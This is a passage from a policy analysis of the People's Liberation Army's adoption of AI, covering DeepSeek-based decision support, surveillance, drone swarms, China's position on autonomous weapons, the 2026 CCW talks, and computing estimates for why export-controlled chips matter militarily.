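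According to the Reuters review, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters couldn't verify this. The comparison is also odd, because planners working at that rate would spend about 17 seconds on each scenario, which is too little time to plan. The researchers' figures don't show whether the system's assessments were any good.

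PLA researchers like DeepSeek partly because they think it needs less computing power than its rivals. They hope to run it on vehicles and drones near the front, where jamming may cut the link to a data centre. They would eventually like to use it at every stage from sensors to command posts. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, argue that DeepSeek could combine radar, satellite and drone data for electronic warfare, so that commanders could respond to enemy signals sooner.

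Other Chinese military authors have doubts, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Experts at the army's artillery and air defence academy think that DeepSeek's R1 model is too large for small autonomous machines, and that its V3 model reasons less well and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. (DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the full versions are the same size, so the experts may have meant a smaller version.) In tests too small to prove much, evaluators at defence institutes found that response times varied and that results were hard to reproduce on a poor network.

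Some actual uses of AI are far from the battlefield. A senior engineer who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in aircraft research. Baptista (2026) reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese military researchers have also used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence.

### Surveillance at home

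BIS cited the monitoring of citizens as one of the dangers that led to the 2022 rule. The police do most of this monitoring and have used AI for it on a large scale for years. According to Probasco and colleagues, most large Chinese cities are full of cameras that can recognise people by their faces or the way they walk. The authorities have aimed much of their surveillance technology at ethnic and religious minorities in Tibet and Xinjiang.

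The PLA's own requests were mostly about guarding bases. One buyer wanted more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and more than 130 pairs of translation glasses. Others wanted cameras that could recognise people in masks, or identify a face turned 60 degrees away with up to 97 per cent accuracy. One asked for a system that could store at least five million faces. The PLA has only about two million people on active duty, so the system may be meant to identify outsiders too, though it could hold several pictures of each person.

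Some of the equipment would handle data from outside the base. The PLA requested visitor terminals that exchange data with the police's mobile network. It also requested software to search thousands of people's online activity for gambling, gaming and the use of VPNs, which can bypass China's internet censorship. The PLA may have wanted the software to monitor its own soldiers, but Probasco and colleagues couldn't tell whether it also meant to monitor civilians.

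Chinese police have more recently begun testing the language model DeepSeek to analyse video, combine case files and advise officers on the street. The Jamestown Foundation reports that most of these projects are still pilots and that police mainly use the model to draft documents. Everyday surveillance in China still depends mostly on cameras and image recognition, much of which was in place before the US export controls.

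### Influence abroad

The PLA uses the term "cognitive domain operations" for efforts to shape what opponents believe and how they decide. In one tender, a buyer asked for a deepfake system with a library of video, sound, pictures and text in at least ten languages. Operators could use it to swap faces in a video and create false scenes with speech. Another buyer wanted a language model to gather and analyse information about the targets of such operations, and others wanted tools to detect deepfakes. At least one buyer requested portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, so the intended audience isn't always foreign.

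PLA researchers have complained that the military lacks people who know foreign languages and cultures well enough to write convincing material, according to the Pentagon's 2024 report, which DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes. A language model can at least write fluent English, which gives the PLA a practical reason to use one.

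The Department of War describes a network of fake accounts, called Spamouflage, that has posted AI-generated content to discredit critics of China in Europe, stir up distrust between the United States and Japan, and support China's claims in the South China Sea. In August 2024 the accounts promoted a deepfake video that appeared to show the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., taking drugs. The department links the network to China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, so it is good evidence of what the Chinese state does but weaker evidence about the PLA.

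### What is in service?

There is also good evidence that Chinese hackers use AI. The Department of War reports that by 2024, hackers linked to the Chinese state had used it to study networks, trick people into giving up access and refine the commands they sent. The department also says the PLA is "investing in and fielding" new satellite technology, including automatic detection and tracking from low orbit, but doesn't distinguish what the PLA already has from what it is still paying for.

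The Pentagon was less impressed by the AI that China's arms industry advertises. Companies have every reason to exaggerate at air shows, but the Pentagon found that the AI features on display at Zhuhai in November 2024 were either hopes for the future or modest tools for narrow jobs. Air shows are a poor guide to secret programmes, though.

The public evidence on decision support, the main use of AI in PLA doctrine, consists of requests, contracts, papers and experiments. Probasco and colleagues write that they can't tell how far the PLA has succeeded in adopting what it asked for, but they think the tenders show China taking concrete steps to match its words. That seems fair, because an army that pays for thousands of small projects is serious about the technology, even if most of them come to nothing.

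All this evidence is also getting old. CSET's documents end in December 2024, and the Pentagon's report mostly covers that year. A six-month project put out to tender in December 2024 should have been finished by mid-2025, and the models that anyone can download have improved greatly since then. The PLA very likely has more AI in use at the end of 2026 than these sources show, but outsiders can't say how much more.

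### Obstacles that Chinese experts see

Chinese defence experts have written frankly about the obstacles to the PLA's use of AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (June 2024) reports that they worry about how the PLA collects, manages and analyses data, and about its ability to develop high-end sensors. They also doubt that its networks would stay secure and connected in a major war. The US military shares some of their worries about networks and about whether it can trust AI, but CSET thinks the problems with data, sensors and testing may be more particular to the PLA.

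The PLA lacks data partly because it hasn't fought in decades, so it has few combat records of its own. Exercises can fill some of the gap if their records are accurate, but Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates and proficiency reports among the effects of corruption in the PLA. A model trained on such records would overestimate how well units perform.

The Chinese experts also worry about the PLA's weak standards for testing and evaluation, which are supposed to catch such errors. Many of them want military AI to be trustworthy before the PLA relies on it. CSET's *Key Takeaways China's Military AI Roadblocks* contrasts this view with some American accounts of Chinese thinking. The short deadlines in the tenders may make testing harder, because six months is enough to build a prototype but probably not to test how it behaves when an adversary is jamming its sensors and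 feeding it false data.

### Software for a weak officer corps

Every large military is interested in decision support, but the PLA has an extra reason. Bresnick (2026) explains in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that Chinese strategists distrust their chain of command and fear that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it. He describes the officer corps as weak and inexperienced. The strategists hope software can supply some of the judgement that officers elsewhere have gained in combat.

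Purges have made the shortage worse. The Department of War says that eight of the 42 military members chosen for the Communist Party's Central Committee in October 2022 have since been removed or are under investigation. Jones and colleagues doubt that the replacements are always good commanders, because the party may care more about their loyalty. PLA units also have both a military commander and a political commissar, which could slow decisions or cause confusion in battle.

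Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, thinks the PLA's centralised decision-making may keep it from getting the full benefit of decision support. If an officer gets a recommendation in seconds and then waits an hour for permission to act on it, most of the speed is lost. Bresnick also questions whether the PLA has enough people with the technical skills to build excellent systems. Inexperienced officers are the least able to notice when a machine's plan is bad.

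Probasco and colleagues warn that if the PLA relies heavily on these AI systems, the result could be miscalculation and escalation. Some of the systems the PLA has asked for would analyze news and social media to assess what foreign governments intend. American officials who send a warning or try to calm a crisis would need to consider how a model might process their message, as well as how a general would interpret it. The CSET researchers don't expect a binding agreement with Beijing on such systems, but they recommend talks, which they think could lead to shared norms and minimum technical standards.

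## How far has China got with autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, whereas a decision support system leaves the decision to fire with an officer. China has displayed many uncrewed weapons, flown some of them, and asked companies for software to control them in large groups. There is no good public evidence that the PLA has fielded an AI weapon that picks out people, vehicles or ships and attacks them without anyone's approval. But China has owned a simpler kind of autonomous weapon since the 1990s.

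### Degrees of autonomy

The word "drone" covers machines that leave very different amounts of work to a human.

- Remote control. A person steers the machine and fires its weapon over a radio link. If an enemy jams the link, the machine can do little except land or fly home.
- Automated navigation. The machine finds its own way to a place that a person has chosen, and avoids obstacles. It doesn't need to know anything about targets.
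- Automated target recognition. Developers train software on labelled pictures until it can mark objects in a camera's view and estimate how likely each one is to be, say, a tank. A person decides whether to attack. Some drones in Ukraine can also fly the last stretch alone after the pilot has chosen the target, so jamming near the target no longer protects it.
- Coordinated swarms. Many machines share their positions and what they see, and divide the work among themselves. If the enemy shoots one down, another takes over its task. Drone light shows look similar, but each drone in them usually follows a path that someone planned in advance.
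- Choosing and attacking alone. The machine finds something that fits its instructions and attacks without asking.

A swarm isn't necessarily closer to killing on its own than a single drone is. Two hundred coordinated drones may only take photographs. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that China bought in the 1990s, works alone. It circles over an area, listens for radar signals and dives into a radar that it detects, without anyone approving that particular target. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention, and the Harpy fits that definition.

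Machines can find radars easily because radars broadcast. A weapon that can recognise a truck or a soldier is harder to build, and worries most people more. If a drone can already mark a truck and steer into it, its makers may need only a small software change to let it attack without waiting for permission, but making it reliable enough to trust is much more work. Outsiders usually can't tell from a photograph whether they have done either.

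### Displayed, tested or fielded

China's military parade in September 2025 featured uncrewed ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. That article summarises a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, the CSET researchers who studied the PLA's tenders. Reuters covered several of the land systems in its 2025 review of papers, patents and tenders.

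| System | Intended use | Stage reached in public | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft for flying with piloted jets | Scouting, jamming or striking | Displayed in September 2025; one type, the GJ-11, has flown with piloted jets | The Decoder on the parade; a Chinese air force video from November 2025 on the flight |
| Uncrewed submarines | Underwater patrols | Displayed in September 2025 | The Decoder |
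| Uncrewed ground vehicles | Combat and support | Displayed in September 2025 | The Decoder |
| Jiutian, a large drone | Carrying and releasing smaller drones | First flight in December 2025 | AVIC, its state-owned maker |
| Swarm of about 200 drones | Joint missions under one soldier | Demonstrated; broadcast in January 2026 | Chinese state television |
| Armed robot dogs | Carrying a gun | Used in drills | State media images, cited by Reuters |
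| Robot dogs that scout in packs | Finding threats and clearing explosives | Requested in November 2024 | Reuters, which couldn't tell whether anyone supplied them |
| Norinco P60 vehicle | Combat support | Unveiled in February 2025 | Communist Party officials, cited by Reuters |

Most of this evidence comes from the Chinese state or manufacturers, who want the weapons to look impressive. Chinese officials said before the parade that all the equipment in it was in active service. That may be true, but a parade doesn't show how many units have a vehicle or what its software can do. The GJ-11 video is better evidence because it shows an aircraft flying in formation, though it doesn't show whether a person or a program would choose its targets.

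Norinco, a state-owned arms company, makes the P60, a vehicle that according to Reuters uses DeepSeek's AI and can carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. This counts as automated navigation. It is unclear what DeepSeek's AI does in the vehicle, and Norinco didn't answer questions about its military use of AI. A large language model is poorly suited to steering around a ditch, which requires reactions within a fraction of a second. It could more plausibly turn a spoken order into a route or a list of tasks.

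Landship Information Technology, which fits AI systems into Norinco's vehicles, said in a February 2025 paper that its technology could rapidly identify targets in satellite images and coordinate with radars and aircraft to carry out operations. That would link target recognition to an attack, but the paper was promotional and may overstate what the technology can do.

Some of this equipment, such as the robot dogs, is close to ordinary commercial products. McFaul and Bresnick found procurement documents in which the PLA sought robot dogs from Unitree and drones from DJI, two Chinese companies with large civilian businesses. Unitree also made the armed dogs in the state media images. A soldier with a handset may well be aiming and firing the guns on those dogs.

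Reuters also found two dozen tenders and patents in which the Chinese military was trying to make drones that can recognise and track targets and fly in formation with little human help. In one patent filing, Beihang University, which is known for military aviation research, used DeepSeek to improve a swarm's decisions against "low, slow, small" threats, meaning other drones and light aircraft. A patent doesn't show that anyone has built the system. Defence against drones is a likely early use for autonomous weapons, since the attackers may arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot and often have nobody on board.

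### Eighty aircraft at once

The PLA has requested a system to control more than 80 "airborne assets" at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. This is one of the most specific signs of its plans for large groups of drones. Probasco and colleagues found the request among the tenders from 2023 and 2024, and treat it as evidence that the PLA wants to coordinate autonomous systems, though "airborne assets" could include piloted aircraft. They don't give the buyer, the price or the type of aircraft, or say whether a company won the contract.

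One person cannot fly 80 aircraft by hand. An operator who looked at each one for ten seconds would need more than 13 minutes to get back to the first. The aircraft would have to navigate and avoid collisions with each other on their own, while software summarized the situation for the operator and passed on general orders, such as to search an area. A team of operators could do more, but they would have to coordinate with one another.

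Communicating over that distance is also difficult. Because the Earth curves, a ground antenna can directly reach an aircraft 200 miles away only if the aircraft flies at roughly 5,500 metres or higher. Many small drones fly much lower, so the PLA would need satellites or other aircraft to relay the signals, and an enemy would try to jam or destroy the relays. A range of 200 miles would be enough to cross the Taiwan Strait and the island itself, although CSET does not connect the request to Taiwan.

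Probasco and colleagues say a system like this could coordinate surveillance and missile attacks, and pass information quickly from sensors to weapons. The published details don't show whether the operator would have to approve an attack. Eighty aircraft could search for ships while officers ashore decided which ones to hit, or the same network could send the aircraft to attack targets they had found themselves.

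Another request from the same collection hints at how the PLA might train such groups. It was for a system that supports deep reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions in a simulation and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. The software would accept feedback on decisions made by humans or other programs. This can produce tactics nobody has thought of, but unlike a real enemy, a simulated one behaves only as its designers expect.

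### DeepSeek as a swarm's commander

McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA request for a DeepSeek-based command and control system for an "unmanned [vehicle] cluster". They added the word "vehicle", so the machines may travel on land, in the air or at sea. "Cluster" probably translates the usual Chinese military word for a swarm. McFaul and Bresnick think such a system could help coordinate drone swarms.

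They don't report how many machines the buyer wanted to control, who the buyer was, or whether anyone delivered the system. They also don't explain how DeepSeek would divide the work with other software. The most sensible division would have the language model interpret a commander's order, assign jobs to the machines and summarise their reports, while conventional software on each machine handled steering. A commander could then say "search the harbour and report any warships" without planning 30 separate routes.

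This would save work, but it would also add the risk that the model misreads the order and the machines carry out the wrong task. A careful army would make a person check the plan before any weapons were involved. It isn't public whether the PLA asked for such a check.

The request is useful evidence for the argument about chips because it links a commercial model to the control of military machines. But it is weak evidence of what the PLA can do today, since a company could add a chat window to an existing drone controller in a few weeks and market it as a DeepSeek command system.

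### Could China be ahead in swarms?

The main reason to think China could lead in drone swarms is that a swarm needs large numbers of cheap aircraft, and China makes most of the world's small commercial drones. The Decoder reports that the CSET researchers see smart manufacturing, robotics and batteries as Chinese strengths that the PLA can draw on. According to Reuters, US officials have described their own drone plans as a response to China's numerical advantage in uncrewed aircraft. If a war uses up thousands of drones a week, the ability to replace them may matter more than slightly better software.

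The CSET researchers also say the PLA is developing swarms that could identify and track targets independently and coordinate attacks on them. The swarm shown on state television is consistent with that goal. But the demonstration doesn't show how the drones would cope with jamming, and the war in Ukraine has shown how hard it is to use autonomous drones effectively on a contested battlefield. The PLA's shortage of data also affects target recognition, since it lacks classified images of foreign equipment and the signals of particular radars. A model trained mostly on publicity photographs of American ships may fail on a dark, blurred image taken from above.

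The tenders could also mean that the PLA is putting more effort into helping people make decisions than into machines that kill on their own. The US military divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, locating and identifying it, tracking it, choosing a weapon and when to use it, attacking, and assessing the result. Most of the targeting requests that Probasco and colleagues found concerned the first three steps, so an officer could still choose the weapon and when to use it.

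The study doesn't show which kind of system gets more money, because it left out most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles and didn't count requests by type. Some of the requests it covers concern weapons themselves, including software to help missiles tell targets from background clutter and to improve how torpedoes home in on submarines.

Both readings are probably partly right. China has a real advantage in making drones and is working on swarms, but there is broader public evidence for software that supports human decisions. The PLA would also need much of that software for autonomous weapons, because the same program can locate a destroyer for an officer or a missile.

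### What China would ban

Chinese officials regularly say that people should stay in control. At a UN meeting in June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). The details allow a good deal more than the broad ban this seems to demand.

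The most important document is China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which divides the weapons into "unacceptable" ones, to be prohibited, and "acceptable" ones, to be regulated. An unacceptable weapon has these characteristics:

- It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
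- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The paper proposes a legal ban on weapons with all five. Few armies would want such a weapon, because it would attack indiscriminately and endanger their own troops. The laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks. The proposed ban would not cover a drone that chose its own targets but attacked only tanks, because it wouldn't be indiscriminate. It also would not cover a drone that its operator could call back.

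Acceptable weapons may have a high degree of autonomy as long as they are always under human control and people can suspend them at any time. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) argues that this is closer to having a supervisor who watches and can step in than to requiring a person to approve every attack. A supervisor with a stop button might not have time to use it during a fast attack by a large swarm. The original Harpy doesn't fit either of the paper's categories well, because it isn't indiscriminate but its operator can't call it back after launch.

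The paper also argues that autonomy outside the decision to kill, for example in a reconnaissance drone, raises no humanitarian concern. That makes sense for a drone that only takes pictures, but it is less convincing for one that passes targets to a missile, because an identification error can kill someone.

Chinese delegates reject the charge that their definition is narrow. *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes interviews in which they said that rapid advances could soon make weapons with no human oversight a reality, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. They have a point about the pace of the technology, but China's proposal would ban a weapon with no human oversight only if it also met the other conditions.

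China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in an October 2025 statement that China supports a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature". China first wants countries to agree on what the weapons are and which ones the rules should cover. China's *Working paper* (2025) adds that countries should balance humanitarian concerns against "legitimate military security needs". So China can support a treaty in principle without accepting limits on the systems it is developing.

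### The November 2026 conference

Countries discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members add separate agreements on particular weapons. Members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. China prefers this forum. By December 2025 a group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, had provisionally agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, according to its *Rolling text* (2025). In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

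The wider UN membership had already moved towards a treaty. In November 2025, 156 countries backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee calling for urgent work on an agreement. China abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against it, according to the Lieber Institute. A year later, 163 countries voted for negotiations, nine abstained and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

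At the review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 21 November 2026, a clear majority initially backed negotiations on a binding agreement by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was then weakened. "Protocol" became "instrument", which need not be binding. At about two in the morning on the last day, the draft still said that countries would "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to these words, and by half past three they had been removed. Under the final text, the experts are to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus.

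JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write the text, and that countries will decide on its legal form afterwards. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described a commitment to develop regulations by 2028. That overstates the agreement, since the members haven't committed themselves to anything binding and each still has a veto.

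Neither Løvold nor JURIST lists China among the countries that blocked the stronger text. China didn't need to block it, because Russian and American objections led to roughly what Beijing had asked for, which was more discussion, by consensus, in its preferred forum. The outcome is also awkward for the US officials who had hoped chip controls would allow time to write rules on military AI, because their own government helped weaken the main attempt to do so.

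### American policy and programmes

ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the United States argues existing law is enough and prefers voluntary guidelines. Its main rule is a Defense Department directive, last rewritten in January 2023, which requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack. The word "appropriate" is about as flexible as the Chinese idea of human control, although the American review process is public.

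The US military is building the same kinds of machines as the PLA. Under its Replicator programme, announced in 2023, it planned to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years, partly to offset China's larger numbers. According to press reports, it had fielded hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. The US Air Force also flew prototypes of two uncrewed combat aircraft in 2025, meant to accompany piloted jets. The Decoder reports that the CSET researchers think advances by the US and China encourage each other.

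The United States has also had a dispute over human control of weapons. The AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The CSET researchers called the designation concerning because they think national security depends on closer work with leading AI companies.

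### The Biden–Xi statement

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. They also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The agreement was a political statement, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it.

The statement covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon, but not the software that informs it. A president could make the final choice and still rely on an AI system that has mistaken a satellite fault for an attack. The statement also places no limit on conventional weapons, so none of the uncrewed aircraft, submarines or swarms that China has shown since then violates it.

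## Why would a data-centre chip matter to an army?

Missiles, drones and fighter jets carry small, older chips that the export controls don't cover, not H100s. Critics pointed this out as soon as the first rule appeared in October 2022. Liu interviewed military commentators for *US ban on chip exports to have little effect on Chinese military*, and they expected the rule to have hardly any effect on Chinese arms production for the time being.

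Even very advanced weapons run on modest hardware. The main processor of the American F-35 fighter is about as fast as a consumer Intel chip from around 2004, according to the same South China Morning Post article. Intel made that chip with a 90-nanometre process. (The figure refers to a generation of manufacturing, and a lower one means more circuits in the same area.) The 2022 limits on Chinese factories applied to logic chips at 16 nanometres or below. A year later Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a military think tank in Beijing, said in the South China Morning Post's *New US export limits on AI chips won't affect PLA immediately* that most PLA weapons in service used 45- and 28-nanometre chips and did not need the A100 or H100.

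Weapon designers have good reasons to use old chips. A chip in a missile has to survive heat, vibration and electronic interference, and engineers trust designs with a long record. Weapons also take so long to develop that a chip chosen when it was new can be old by the time the weapon enters service. Power is another limit. An H100 can draw 700 watts, which would empty a small camera drone's battery within minutes. Song Zhongping, one of the commentators Liu interviewed, added that decades of Western arms embargoes had forced China to make its own processors for weapons and spacecraft.

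The objection is correct about the chips inside weapons, but an army can use data-centre chips elsewhere, in laboratories that develop weapons or in headquarters during a war. Zhou himself said the army also needed supercomputers and large language models, though he thought China had developed substitutes for the American chips.

### What an army can do with large chips

Suppose engineers want a drone that recognises warships. They train a large model in a data centre, using labelled pictures. The model may be too big and slow for a drone, so they shrink it. One method, distillation, trains a small model to reproduce the large one's answers. Another, quantization, stores each parameter with fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, at some loss of accuracy. The finished model runs on a chip that uses a few watts. The drone carries only that chip, although the data-centre chips did most of the calculation.

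For simple recognition, though, the engineers may not need the best data-centre chips. A typical ship-spotting program has tens of millions of parameters, roughly a thousandth of the number a large language model uses for each piece of text. A few gaming cards can train it. Bresnick, who supports the controls, accepts that several applications of computer vision don't necessarily need advanced chips. He thinks the need is greater for combining data from many sensors, language models and decision support.

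Simulations run on large chips can also replace some experiments. To simulate a missile in flight, engineers divide the air around it into millions of small cells and calculate the pressure and temperature in each, moment by moment. An AI chip can work on many cells at once. Engineers can use similar methods to calculate how an aircraft will look to a radar or an infrared camera before anyone builds it. According to McFaul and Bresnick, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s in May 2025 for electromagnetic and infrared modelling. It planned to use language models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. This is a little odd, because conventional physics programs normally do these calculations. The laboratory may have wanted the language models to write code or interpret results.

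AI chips help less with physics than their advertised speeds suggest. AI models tolerate rough arithmetic, so chipmakers devote most of the circuits to 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many physics simulations need 64 bits. By Nvidia's figures, the H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second but only 67 trillion at 64 bits. That is still fast enough to let engineers test many more designs. But the nuclear powers developed their bombs and missiles on far slower machines, so a shortage of H100s wouldn't stop China from building either.

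Armies also simulate battles. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes using AI-enabled simulation to train soldiers who have never fought and to produce data for a future "command brain" that would help run a war. The command brain is a distant prospect, but the simulations are more practical because a computer can run the same battle thousands of times with small changes. More computing power allows more runs.

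In a headquarters, trained models could go through more pictures, intercepted messages and documents than analysts could. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a single DeepSeek-based system that would translate several languages, extract important information, analyse flight paths and compare images.

Computing power may help an army most directly in cyber operations. An attacker can run many copies of a model at once, each searching a different program for flaws, and can test attacks in a laboratory. McFaul and Bresnick found a March 2025 notice from a military unit in Anhui province for a cyber range, a practice network for training hackers and defenders. The unit wanted the range to work with DeepSeek and other large models and to offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The notice doesn't show that the PLA has used such tools against a real target.

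### How much computing does training take?

Engineers estimate the arithmetic needed to train a language model with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the pieces that software splits text into, and each averages about three quarters of an English word. For every token, the model multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a total, which is two operations per parameter. Calculating how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more.

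DeepSeek-V3, which came out in late 2024, is a useful example because its makers published the figures. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model and leaves the rest idle. The rule therefore uses the smaller number. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the calculation is

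6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about 3.3 million billion billion. DeepSeek reports that the full training took 2.788 million hours of H800 time, counting each chip separately, on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Dividing the hours by the number of chips gives 1,361 hours, or 57 days. The main stage, in which the model learned from the 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days, which fits DeepSeek's statement that this stage lasted less than two months.

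The two sets of figures also fit each other. If 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations took 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip did about 340 trillion useful operations a second. That is roughly a third of the H800's maximum speed for 16-bit arithmetic, a believable rate for a large training run. (DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the maximum is twice as high.)

One H800 would have needed 318 years for the same job, and 16 would have needed 20 years, so a developer can't make up for a lack of chips by waiting a little longer.

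DeepSeek's figures, including the well-known cost of $5.6 million, leave out its earlier research and experiments, so they understate what it took to produce the model. The $5.6 million also assumes that the chips rent for $2 an hour. Gregory Allen, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, puts the market price of a leading chip in late 2025 at $25,000 to $60,000. At that price, buying 2,048 of them would cost about $50 million to $120 million, excluding buildings and electricity. Other developers have used many more chips. OpenAI needed about 25,000 to train GPT-4, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which cites expert estimates that a single leading model could require millions by 2030.

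### How much does it take to run a finished model?

Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. It mainly requires enough memory to hold the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in 16 bits, or two bytes. Two H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold the model and leave 20 gigabytes for the text it is processing. Quantizing the parameters to 4 bits shrinks the model to 35 gigabytes, which fits on two high-end gaming cards. The answers get somewhat worse, but they may be good enough for translating documents or sorting reports.

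The full DeepSeek-V3 needs a lot of memory because all 671 billion parameters have to be available, even though the model uses only a small fraction of them at a time. At 8 bits each, they take up 671 gigabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's H20 chips has 768 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia said the H20 would "not enhance anyone's military capabilities", according to The Decoder. That claim is hard to accept as a general statement when one ordinary server of these chips can hold the model that PLA units keep asking for.

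The number of chips needed also depends on the workload. Suppose an intelligence unit intercepts a million messages a day, each 500 tokens long, and wants a 70-billion-parameter model to read them all. Reading takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the total is 7 × 10¹⁹ operations. At the speed DeepSeek achieved in training, two or three chips could finish in a day. If the unit also wants the model to reason about each message, writing 10,000 tokens each time, the work grows about twentyfold. The unit would then need at least 50 chips, and probably several times that, because chips run less efficiently when a model is writing text than when it is reading.

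Adapting an existing model to military work takes more chips than running it but fewer than training one from scratch. With common training methods, the chips must hold about 16 bytes per parameter, because they store the proposed adjustments and running averages along with the model. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 1,120 gigabytes of memory, and 16 H100s have 1,280. The PLA laboratory that asked for 16 H100s named a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, so it may have wanted to retrain the model on its own data as well as run it. Retraining can take relatively little computing. DeepSeek used only 5,000 chip-hours, less than a five-hundredth of V3's training total, on the last stage, which taught the model to follow instructions and improved its reasoning with examples from another DeepSeek model.

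The controls can therefore hinder a civilian laboratory that wants to train a leading model, but they can do little about a military unit that downloads the finished model. A government can also notice thousands of missing chips more easily than a missing box of eight. A trader could fill an order for two or sixteen chips from stock, although this does not show that the PLA's requests led to deliveries.

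McFaul and Bresnick argue that the controls will hamper the PLA because, as far as they know, commercial laboratories develop China's most capable models and the PLA then adopts them. If the laboratories fall behind, the PLA gets a weaker model, but it keeps the models it has already downloaded and could also use open-weight models from other countries. So by this route the controls can at most limit how good the PLA's next model is, and only if they slow the laboratories down.

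### Allen's case for the chips

Allen, who directed strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center before moving to CSIS, has made perhaps the fullest case that data-centre chips matter to military power. In a December 2026 NPR interview, *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026), he was still warning that American chips could help China threaten US military superiority.

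Allen's main example is Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began using AI to analyse drone footage in 2017. In CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, he explains that the Pentagon's existing computers were completely unsuited to the work, so the team had to build new infrastructure and buy large numbers of GPUs. The project's budget eventually passed $250 million a year, with a significant share spent on computing. He argues that China's military had the same need at about the same time, but had to buy American AI chips because Chinese companies didn't make any. He quotes the line "No chip, no AI" from a 2018 report by Tsinghua University in Beijing.

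Allen also thinks the chips will matter to nearly everything an army does. In 2023 testimony published by CSIS, he compared AI to electricity and computers. Almost all American military capabilities use them today, though some began to decades before others. He points out that the parallel chips that suit AI can also simulate hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons.

Maven is good evidence that an army needs AI chips, but weaker evidence that it needs the chips the United States now restricts. Nvidia's fastest data-centre chip at the end of 2017 was the V100. It has a total processing performance of 2,000 and a performance density of about 2.5, which puts it below every threshold in the 2023 rule. With only chips of that class, the PLA could still repeat much of what Maven did in its first years. Allen's argument therefore has to rest on later technology, mainly large language models and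 the systems armies want to build with them.

Allen has a stronger point about China as a whole. In his December 2025 Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he called computing resources almost certainly the largest single US advantage over China in AI. He said that without the Biden administration's controls, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China. An army can't build such a cluster, but it can use the models that civilian companies train on one.

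### Do data, integration and people matter more?

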